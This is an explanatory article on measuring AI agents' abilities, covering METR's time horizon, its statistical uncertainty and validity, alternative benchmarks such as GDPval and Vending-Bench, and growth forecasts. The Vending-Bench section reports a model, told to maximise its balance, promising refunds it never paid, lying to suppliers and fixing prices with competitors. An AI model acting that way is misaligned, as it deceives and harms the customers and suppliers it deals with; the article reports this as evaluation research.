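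*BRIDGE* (2026) connects benchmark results to human completion times at the level of individual tasks. It applies item-response theory to models' results on several benchmarks to place every task on an abstract difficulty scale. It then uses the tasks with known human times to find how difficulty relates to human time, and estimates from this how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. This could save a great deal of human work, but it assumes that the relationship also holds for the untimed tasks. For a benchmark full of puzzles that people find easy and models find hard, the estimated human times would be much too long.

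Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework, from educational testing, as a precedent for METR's use of human time. The framework ties ability scores from reading tests to the difficulty of actual texts.

METR now has its own index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues included it in their November 2026 report on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and they describe its statistical model separately from their checks on the time horizon. Capability indices are also relevant to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

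*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes measuring a task's difficulty in money, another unit that people understand. The difficulty is what the task currently costs to complete, counting both human labour and running AI. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour needs three hours and uses $40 worth of AI, the task's difficulty is $340. The post argues that timing people without AI has become difficult because few programmers want to do long tasks that way. Human times proved impossible to collect for MirrorCode, one of Epoch's programming benchmarks. Measuring cost instead lets people work with agents as they normally would. But the cost of a given task will fall as AI improves, so a fair comparison between years would need prices from a fixed date.

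### Would an expert prefer the AI's work?

A high ECI does not guarantee work that an employer would accept. Hong gave six models, including the two models with the highest ECI, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Several tests therefore use human judgments of the finished product instead of an abstract scale.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, in nine of the largest sectors of the US economy. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. A task might require a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and comes with the files a worker would have had. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete a task.

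A professional and the model both complete each task. Other experts from the same occupation then compare the two results without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer or rate them equally good. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%, ahead of GPT-5 at 38.8%. GPT-4o, then a little over a year old, scored about 12%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

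A score of 83% means that experts thought the model's product at least as good as one professional's in 83% of comparisons, not that the model could take over 83% of the work in these occupations. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and the reason for a loss could be anything from clumsy formatting to an error that would harm a patient. The tasks also come with complete instructions, and the model has one attempt at each, whereas people in most of these jobs spend much of the day working out what the client wants and revising drafts after criticism.

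Judgments of quality vary too. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time and was much cheaper. The researchers also estimated that models did the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than the experts, but that estimate covers only running the model, not the human work of checking and correcting the results.

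As models' scores against professionals approach 100%, those scores reveal less about which model is best. The testing company Artificial Analysis therefore compares models with one another on the 220 public tasks. A language model judges each pair of work products, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses a logistic curve much like ECI's, but it compares each model with another model instead of a test. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. The ratings can rise indefinitely, but they don't show how the models compare with people.

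### Would a client or a maintainer accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. Most are types of work offered on the freelancing site Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural drawings, product designs and small computer games. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

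Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the agent's work is accepted.

Manus was the best agent in the first results, from October 2025, with an automation rate of 2.5% (six of 240 projects). Common reasons for rejection were poor quality, missing parts and files that would not open. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month, reached 3.75% (nine projects). That model is a year older than Claude Fable 5.2 and scores about 24 ECI points lower, so its result is a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

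GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within two months of each other, yet their best scores were 47.6% and 2.5%, respectively. Task length can explain only a small part of this gap, since the typical freelance project in the Remote Labor Index was less than twice as long as the average GDPval task. The kind of work differs much more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, which a language model can produce with familiar tools, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and then check how an animation or a three-dimensional model looks. Either score alone could have given a badly mistaken view of how much paid work agents could do.

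In programming, the natural judge of a change is the project's maintainer, who decides what to accept. METR reviewed 15 code changes in 2025 and found that work could pass every test and still need substantial repairs before it could be merged into the project's official version. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released on 27 October 2026, grades a change on whether the maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November.

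Judging a change by whether a maintainer would merge it is closer to real use than running automatic tests, because the maintainer also has to keep working with the code afterwards. A change may work and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or alter parts of the program that nobody asked to change. But maintainers differ in how strict they are. Merging is also a yes-or-no decision, so a change that needs one more line of documentation can be rejected just like one that needs rewriting.

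### Running a business for a simulated year

Most of these tests end once the agent hands in one piece of work. Some jobs have no such endpoint, and doing them well depends on thousands of small decisions that fit together. Chen and colleagues call this coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with one developing picture of its goal and plan. An agent loses coherence when it forgets an earlier commitment, contradicts itself or drifts towards a different goal.

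*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a task in which each decision is easy. The agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, orders drinks and snacks, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and an economic model calculates how much customers buy based on prices, the weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods.

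Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,218 at the end of five runs. A person who tried the task for five hours made $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it, which the simulation did not allow. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

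Backlund and Petersson found that such breakdowns had almost no relationship to when the agent's memory filled up, which is when the earlier part of the run no longer fits into the text it works from. The correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Agents usually went wrong after misunderstanding something specific, such as believing that goods had arrived before they had, and then based further decisions on the mistake.

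In November 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average of about $5,480, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to about $8,020 in February 2026. Both results were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

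A bank balance is easy to understand and has no fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show why an agent earned what it did. An agent may earn little because it lost track of its plan, negotiated badly or happened to meet poor suppliers. Chen and colleagues observe that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, which is why many researchers now examine the whole record of a run. The record also shows how an agent made its money. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised customers refunds that it never paid, lied to suppliers and, in a version of the test with several agents, agreed on prices with competitors. All of this could increase its score, but a real company would probably not want an employee to do it.

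### The measures compared

The time horizon and its alternatives differ in what they need from people as well as in what they measure.

| Measure | Unit | Grader | Human comparison | Upper limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Human working time | Mostly code | Timed attempts, or estimates | About 16 hours on the January 2026 suite | Timing skilled people on long tasks |
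| ECI | Points on an abstract scale | Each benchmark's own grader | None | No maximum, but needs benchmarks that are still hard | Low where benchmark results already exist |
| GDPval | Share of comparisons won or tied | Experts in the same occupation | One professional's work on each task | 100% | Experts' time to write, complete and judge tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects accepted | Three evaluators per project | The freelancer's work | 100% | Collecting projects and judging the results by hand |
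| FrontierCode 2.0 | Percentage score | A test of whether a maintainer would merge the change | The maintainer's standard | 100% | Judging code beyond whether it passes tests |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Dollars after a simulated year | The simulation | An estimate of what a good strategy would earn | No fixed maximum; a good strategy earns about $63,000 | Very long runs, repeated to average out luck |

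## How certain are the scores and the growth trend?

METR's estimate of how fast the best time horizon doubles is much more precise than its estimate of any single model's horizon. On the January 2026 suite, METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon was 117 to 480 minutes, so the upper end is about four times the lower. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, so the upper end is only about one and a half times the lower.

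METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, a way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample used. A program builds a simulated suite by randomly drawing task families from the real one, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. It can draw the same item several times and miss others. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. The interval mostly shows how much a horizon might change if METR had written other tasks of the same kind.

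Comparisons between models are more certain than the intervals suggest, because the models faced the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes overlaps heavily with GPT-5's, but an unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both models' horizons together.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the shortage of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is lopsided, extending from less than half the estimate to five and a half times the estimate.

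The reason is that the suite contained very few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with an estimated human time of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. Imaginary suites that contain few of those five can give a much longer horizon, because they have few failures to limit the fitted curve. Suites that contain several copies of them give a shorter horizon, but the change is smaller because the model still succeeds on many shorter tasks.

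The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its estimates for the rest can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one of the contributor's own tasks and 10 hours for the hard version.

The contributor also describes a problem that affects tasks METR did time. Suppose one task takes people between one and ten hours, and another takes between one and 100. If people finished both, the two would get about the same human time, because few people will spend 50 hours on a test problem and the slow attempts at the second task would almost never enter the average.

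Adding long tasks helps narrow the intervals. When METR increased the number of these tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the model's estimate. METR still called the intervals very wide.

### Other tasks, other software, another curve

The bootstrap accounts for chance in the selection of tasks like those already in the suite, but not for changes in the kind of task, which can shift the estimates substantially. In the January 2026 revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% to 3.6 minutes, just outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

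METR replaced its evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect in the same revision. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the original tasks with both programs.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
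| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

These differences of up to a third go in both directions, and some are probably noise. When METR repeated the comparison on the new suite with three of these models, the horizons barely differed between Vivaria and Inspect. o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so its apparent loss had disappeared. METR also ran models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to programmers, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. This is somewhat surprising, since many programmers credit these products with much of the recent progress. The result suggests that METR's horizon estimates depend less on the choice among competent scaffolds than on the choice of tasks.

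The choice of curve has begun to matter more as the suite saturates. When METR corrected its regularization mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes in February and about 12 hours in early March. In its note on the correction, METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

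The 80% horizons are less reliable because the standard curve has only two parameters and so can't fit the top of the curve separately, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but it used this one because it had treated the 80% figure as little more than a check and wanted a method that readers could easily understand.

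Errors in the human time estimates also flatten the curve. If a task labelled as eight hours really takes two, a model's success on it counts as success on a long task. If a task labelled as ten minutes really takes two hours, a failure counts as failure on a short one. METR expects such errors to lower 80% horizons in general, and to raise the 50% horizon for the strongest models, whose 50% point lies near the long end of the suite.

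### Could a developer train for the test?

Anyone who knows which tasks decide the score might be able to raise it without making the model better at other work. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post that appeared on the day of METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, makes this argument. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR's public description of HCAST gives the subject of each task. Most of those in the one-to-four-hour range involve machine-learning engineering or capture-the-flag contests, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. A developer could commission training problems on these subjects, and a few extra successes would lengthen the horizon.

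A few tasks can strongly affect a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The estimate was that low because the model failed all six of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were hacking contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons, which would mean the horizon partly reflected the company's safety policy.

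The suite's tasks take humans between one second and 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings, so its 170 tasks average ten per doubling. Ignoring the task weights, a model that solves one more task raises its time horizon by roughly a tenth of a doubling, or 7%, and it needs about ten more to double its horizon. Luck on one or two tasks therefore changes the horizon little compared with the width of the confidence intervals, but training aimed at the subjects the suite tests could raise it substantially.

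The post's author thinks companies probably have their own reasons to train on machine learning and security problems, and OpenAI has openly said it targets such skills for its Codex models. The score can then rise faster than ability elsewhere without anyone meaning to game it, and the author does not accuse any developer of cheating.

METR has some evidence on whether models have already seen the tasks themselves. About 15% of its tasks are public, and when it leaves them out, 50% horizons generally stay about the same. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40% because it did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks those successes look legitimate. This check can't rule out training on similar subjects, which would also help a model on the private tasks.

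### Why errors in human times hardly affect the slope

If every human time in the suite is half what it should be, all the points on METR's logarithmic chart are too low by the same distance, and the line through them keeps its slope. Only an error that is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, or the reverse, can change the slope.

ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 with METR's own data. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis instead allowed for three sources of uncertainty in those times: averages based on only a few people, failed attempts, and estimates for tasks that no person had completed. This made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.

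A larger danger is that the human times are all wrong in the same direction, for example because METR hired unusually fast people. ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if every human time were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people on the same task. Horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become about 5 hours or 28. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

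Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which might bias the growth trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the ten-minute tasks, so that the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. Growth from a ten-minute horizon to an eight-hour one, which is a 48-fold increase or 5.6 doublings, would then be a 96-fold increase, or 6.6 doublings, over the same period. A measured doubling time of seven months would really have been about six. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who did which tasks.

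### What the slope still depends on

The slope is robust to measurement errors, but it depends on the period measured. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The revised suite later gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. For the period since 2023, METR's interval on the original suite was 129 to 211 days, and the revised estimate of 131 days is barely inside it. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than those from two independent suites.

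*How to game the METR plot* raises the possibility that the method might produce steady doubling almost automatically. It recalculates the horizons from each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks the model solved, and gets the same trend. A commenter on the post gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. These figures fit a rise of about six percentage points per doubling, which is the result of spreading 100 points over 17 doublings. The same progress can therefore look like a modest rise in the share of tasks solved or like a doubling of the horizon.

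A METR employee, speaking for himself, replied that the exponential trend does not come from the choice of curve. He replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still found exponential growth. In his view, the trend arises because each doubling of human completion time contains a fairly similar number of tasks and because models' raw scores have risen at a steady rate. Another commenter assumed no particular curve and estimated the success rate at each task length using only tasks of about that length. The trend was similar, though the intervals were somewhat wider because METR's curve also draws on much shorter and longer tasks. Steady growth was not inevitable, since the horizons would have stalled if models' scores had stalled for a year.

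Changing the definition of the horizon has a far greater effect than changing the curve. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which the model is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

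This definition is attractive in principle, because a fixed 50% standard may be harsh on very long tasks that few people complete. But it makes the level extremely unstable. Each curve is a straight line when the log-odds of success are plotted against doublings of task length, so the horizon is the point at which two lines cross:

log₂(horizon) = (α_model − α_human) / (β_model − β_human)

When the two lines fall at nearly the same rate, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, so a tiny change in it has an enormous effect on the horizon. Suppose the top is 2 and the horizon is in minutes. The lines cross after ten doublings, at about 17 hours, if the slopes differ by 0.2, but after 20 doublings, at about two years, if they differ by 0.1. A follow-up post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives a more extreme case, equal to more than 800,000 years. The original author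 conceded that the horizons are very sensitive to the human data, but replied that a stronger human baseline only moved the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026.

Agreement with other benchmarks also supports the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January 2026 update, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. However, Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, where a computer can check answers and so provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

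A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that METR's comparison of its trend with trends on benchmarks in other fields proves little because those benchmarks share the faults of METR's own. Many of them rely on annotators' guesses of how long tasks take people, use similarly unrealistic tasks and are targets of intensive training. If all the benchmarks err in the same way, they can agree and still be wrong. This objection is strongest against the claim that AI abilities in general are doubling at a certain rate. It is weaker against the narrower claim about software tasks of the kind METR uses, for which the trend has now held across two versions of the task suite.

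### Extending the line

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is a starting point for extrapolation. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The report also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

If the time horizon were 40 hours, it would have to double about 5.6 times to reach a work year of about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long. That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and more than 39 months at the original seven.

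An error in the starting level matters much less than the choice between the two growth rates, which makes a difference of 19 months. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, that would add about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. The choice of rate also affects predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the discussion of *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, one forecaster says AGI would be hard to reach within a few years if doublings kept taking seven months. With four-month doublings, the forecaster's model usually still puts AGI after 2027, but the date can be close to 2027.

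Both calculations assume a constant doubling time. In a faster-than-exponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares four assumptions, all starting from 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 130 hours | 430 hours | 39 to 40 months |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% longer each time | 320 hours | 1,600 hours | 26 months |
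| 3.6 months throughout | 400 hours | 4,100 hours | 20 months |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 580 hours | 55,000 hours | 16 months |

The three assumptions that start at 3.6 months give results that differ by less than a factor of two after one year. After two years, the highest result is more than 30 times the lowest. In the last row, the doublings take 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on. Together they never add up to more than 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after three years.

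An infinite horizon would mean only that longer tasks had stopped being harder for the agent. Cotra argues that something like this might happen because teams routinely break months-long projects into smaller pieces, whereas nobody can usefully divide a one-hour bug fix among several people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and together complete software projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole could itself take two months.

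Another argument for acceleration is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The main argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning as quickly as they have. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes much of the recent growth to this increase, which could be very fast while reinforcement learning used a small part of companies' total computing power, but not once it uses a sizable share. The post's author expects growth to return to its earlier pace after that.

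Past data can't show which of these is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable trend shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four described the past and predicted data left out of the fit almost equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found that a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, fitted the original data poorly, which is evidence against that kind of acceleration but not against gentler kinds. Doublings may also not be comparable along the scale, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

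### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several people's forecasts can be compared with later measurements, though only over a short period. Some overestimated progress in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, less than a third of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. METR's first estimate above eight hours came about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

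*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a rapid path to superhuman AI and includes a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon. In the thread tdo started on GPT-5's results, a commenter noted that the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon initially estimated at 1 hour 3 minutes. Alternative curve fits might double that figure, but it would still be only about half the forecast. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high. According to another commenter in the thread, it predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual best was about 75%.

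Naam later compared the *AI 2027* curve with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the curve's 80% horizons were more than 100 times too long. That ratio overstates the forecasters' error on METR's measure because it also reflects the difference between test tasks and the companies' own work.

Forecasts for 2026 tended to be too low. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would start to slow that year. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November gives no sign of slowing, but a trend fitted to several years of models would show a recent slowdown only gradually.

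Cotra's January forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. The horizon reported in November, a 40-hour work week, is already at the upper end of her range. It also matches the faster trend, in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 2.9 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours take between ten and eleven months.

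In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure is well short of that, with little of the year left. But by then METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, and the January revision had shown that changing the tasks can move the result a lot.

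## Is human working time a good measure of how hard a task is for an AI?

The time horizon rests on the assumptions that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight.

The time a task takes a person doesn't necessarily show how hard it is for an AI. Sorting 10,000 records by date would take a person days, but a short program can do it in a second. AI agents have often failed to click the right button on a crowded screen, which takes a person a moment.

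On METR's own tasks, though, human time is strongly linked to difficulty for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in success rate, averaged over all the models they tested. In *BRIDGE*, which infers difficulty from the models' results alone, the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty among METR's original tasks.

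These figures look better than they would if the tasks were closer in length. A measure that could only tell one-second questions from eight-hour projects would already do quite well. Human time is a much worse guide to whether an AI will find a 20-minute task harder than a five-minute one.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from a version of METR's formula in which all the AIs share one slope, because METR (2026) had found that this predicts results on unseen tasks better than giving each AI its own. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f:

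log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

As before, p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α reflects the AI's ability. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for every AI and can take any smooth shape that never falls. If METR's assumption held exactly, f would be a straight line.

The curve relating human working time to difficulty for an AI is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes them three.

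This is why raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is a smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human working time adds a tenth of a point of difficulty inside the flat stretch and one point outside it. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so an AI would need to gain about 0.33 points of ability to get from three minutes to 30, and 3.3 points to get from there to five hours. The flat stretch also makes horizons hard to measure, because a small error in the estimate of ability produces a large error in the estimated horizon.

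Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by dividing the suite's 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, including the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The curved version scored better than the straight line on all 12.

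Much of the improvement in fit came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest ones, the straight and curved versions are nearly the same, so the horizons of the best recent models hardly change. But the result gives reason for caution about longer tasks, because the curve may not stay straight beyond the 30 hours that METR's suite covers, and a straight-line fit would not reveal another flat stretch.

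One possible cause of the flat stretch is how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Long instructions add to the time a person takes, but they don't necessarily make the task harder for a model that reads them in seconds.

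### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Repeated runs by the same AI show that tasks of the same length also differ a great deal in difficulty. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each run of a task, six runs would all end the same way only 3% of the time, compared with 53% of the time if its chance were 90%. For any given AI, the chance of success on most tasks in the suite is far from 50%, so the straight-line formula predicts that about 60% of all sets of runs will end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% did.

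Human time can therefore predict what share of two-hour tasks an agent will complete much better than it can predict which ones. To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian built a second statistical model, in which each task has its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

Related tasks share a family effect, and each task also has its own task effect. The model also allows for similarity between repeated runs, so eight identical results count as less evidence than eight independent ones. This version, too, beat the straight line on all 12 scores.

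The variation between tasks makes it harder to say why human time works as a measure at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't confirm the common explanation, which is that longer tasks have more steps and each step is another chance to fail. When a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as is typical in METR's results, the same curve can arise whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as the agent works through a task. The success rate can fall with length simply because a larger share of the longer tasks are ones the agent can't do.

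Zhao also tested the effect of length directly, using a task whose steps a program could check one by one. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer input lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. Length itself can therefore make a task harder, at least for an artificial task like this one.

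### An ability score with a label in minutes

METR fits a straight line to the relationship between human working time and task difficulty. Its published horizons therefore don't look odd between two and 30 minutes, where a curve in that relationship would otherwise be expected to show.

In the version with a shared slope, the logarithm of an AI's horizon is α/β, which is its ability on a different scale. With the curve, finding the horizon also requires looking up the human time whose difficulty matches the AI's ability. Nguyen and Fithian skipped this step and plotted the abilities from their fuller model, stretched and shifted to fit METR's chart. These rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the fuller model's own horizons did.

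The match occurs because each AI's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, while the bend affects only one part of the suite. METR's method therefore gets the score about right but converts it into minutes slightly inaccurately. The steady growth on METR's chart is growth in this score. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth, but they argue that if the conversion really is curved, METR's figure should not be called a time horizon, even if it is a useful measure of ability.

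### Whose working time?

Human time also depends on who does the work. The newcomers whom METR times lack what Kwa and colleagues call context. This is information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. For example, someone who maintains a program may remember a similar bug and know which file to open and whether the team would accept a quick fix.

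How hard a task appears can depend heavily on whose time is measured. One real problem from METR's own code involved writing simple comments in ten files. People who maintained the code needed less than five minutes, while a contractor needed 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all of about 30 attempts. These failures are surprising if the problem is rated by the maintainers' time, which makes it one of the easiest, but they are about what METR's curve predicts for a task that takes as long as the contractor needed.

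METR times newcomers mainly because the agent is also new to the task. But the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools or techniques that the code used, while the models knew those but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Kwa and colleagues tried only a handful of problems, so there is little evidence that contractors' times are the better guide.

The choice of whose time to use could change the measured horizon a lot. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on every task, as they did on these problems, a model's 12-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes in maintainers' time. The difference is probably smaller on METR's suite, because METR designed its tasks to require little context. Even so, METR warns on its results page that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert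 would need.

METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which instead shortens the measured times, though engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster still. METR also says that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the average human times by about 25%.

The difference between newcomers and insiders starts to disappear on very long tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the target for their forecast partly because new employees have usually learned enough by then to start being useful. The time a person spends on a month-long task would include much of that learning, and an agent that could do such tasks might be able to pick up context as an employee does.

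### Five questions about validity

METR's measure links an ability score to something outside the test, human working time. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring and offer five questions for judging whether such a measure has construct validity. They assume favourable answers to the first three and test only the last two. Other evidence helps to answer the first three for METR's suite.

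1. Are the tasks representative of the work that people care about? Only partly. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they lack much of the messiness of real jobs. METR also tends to write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection.
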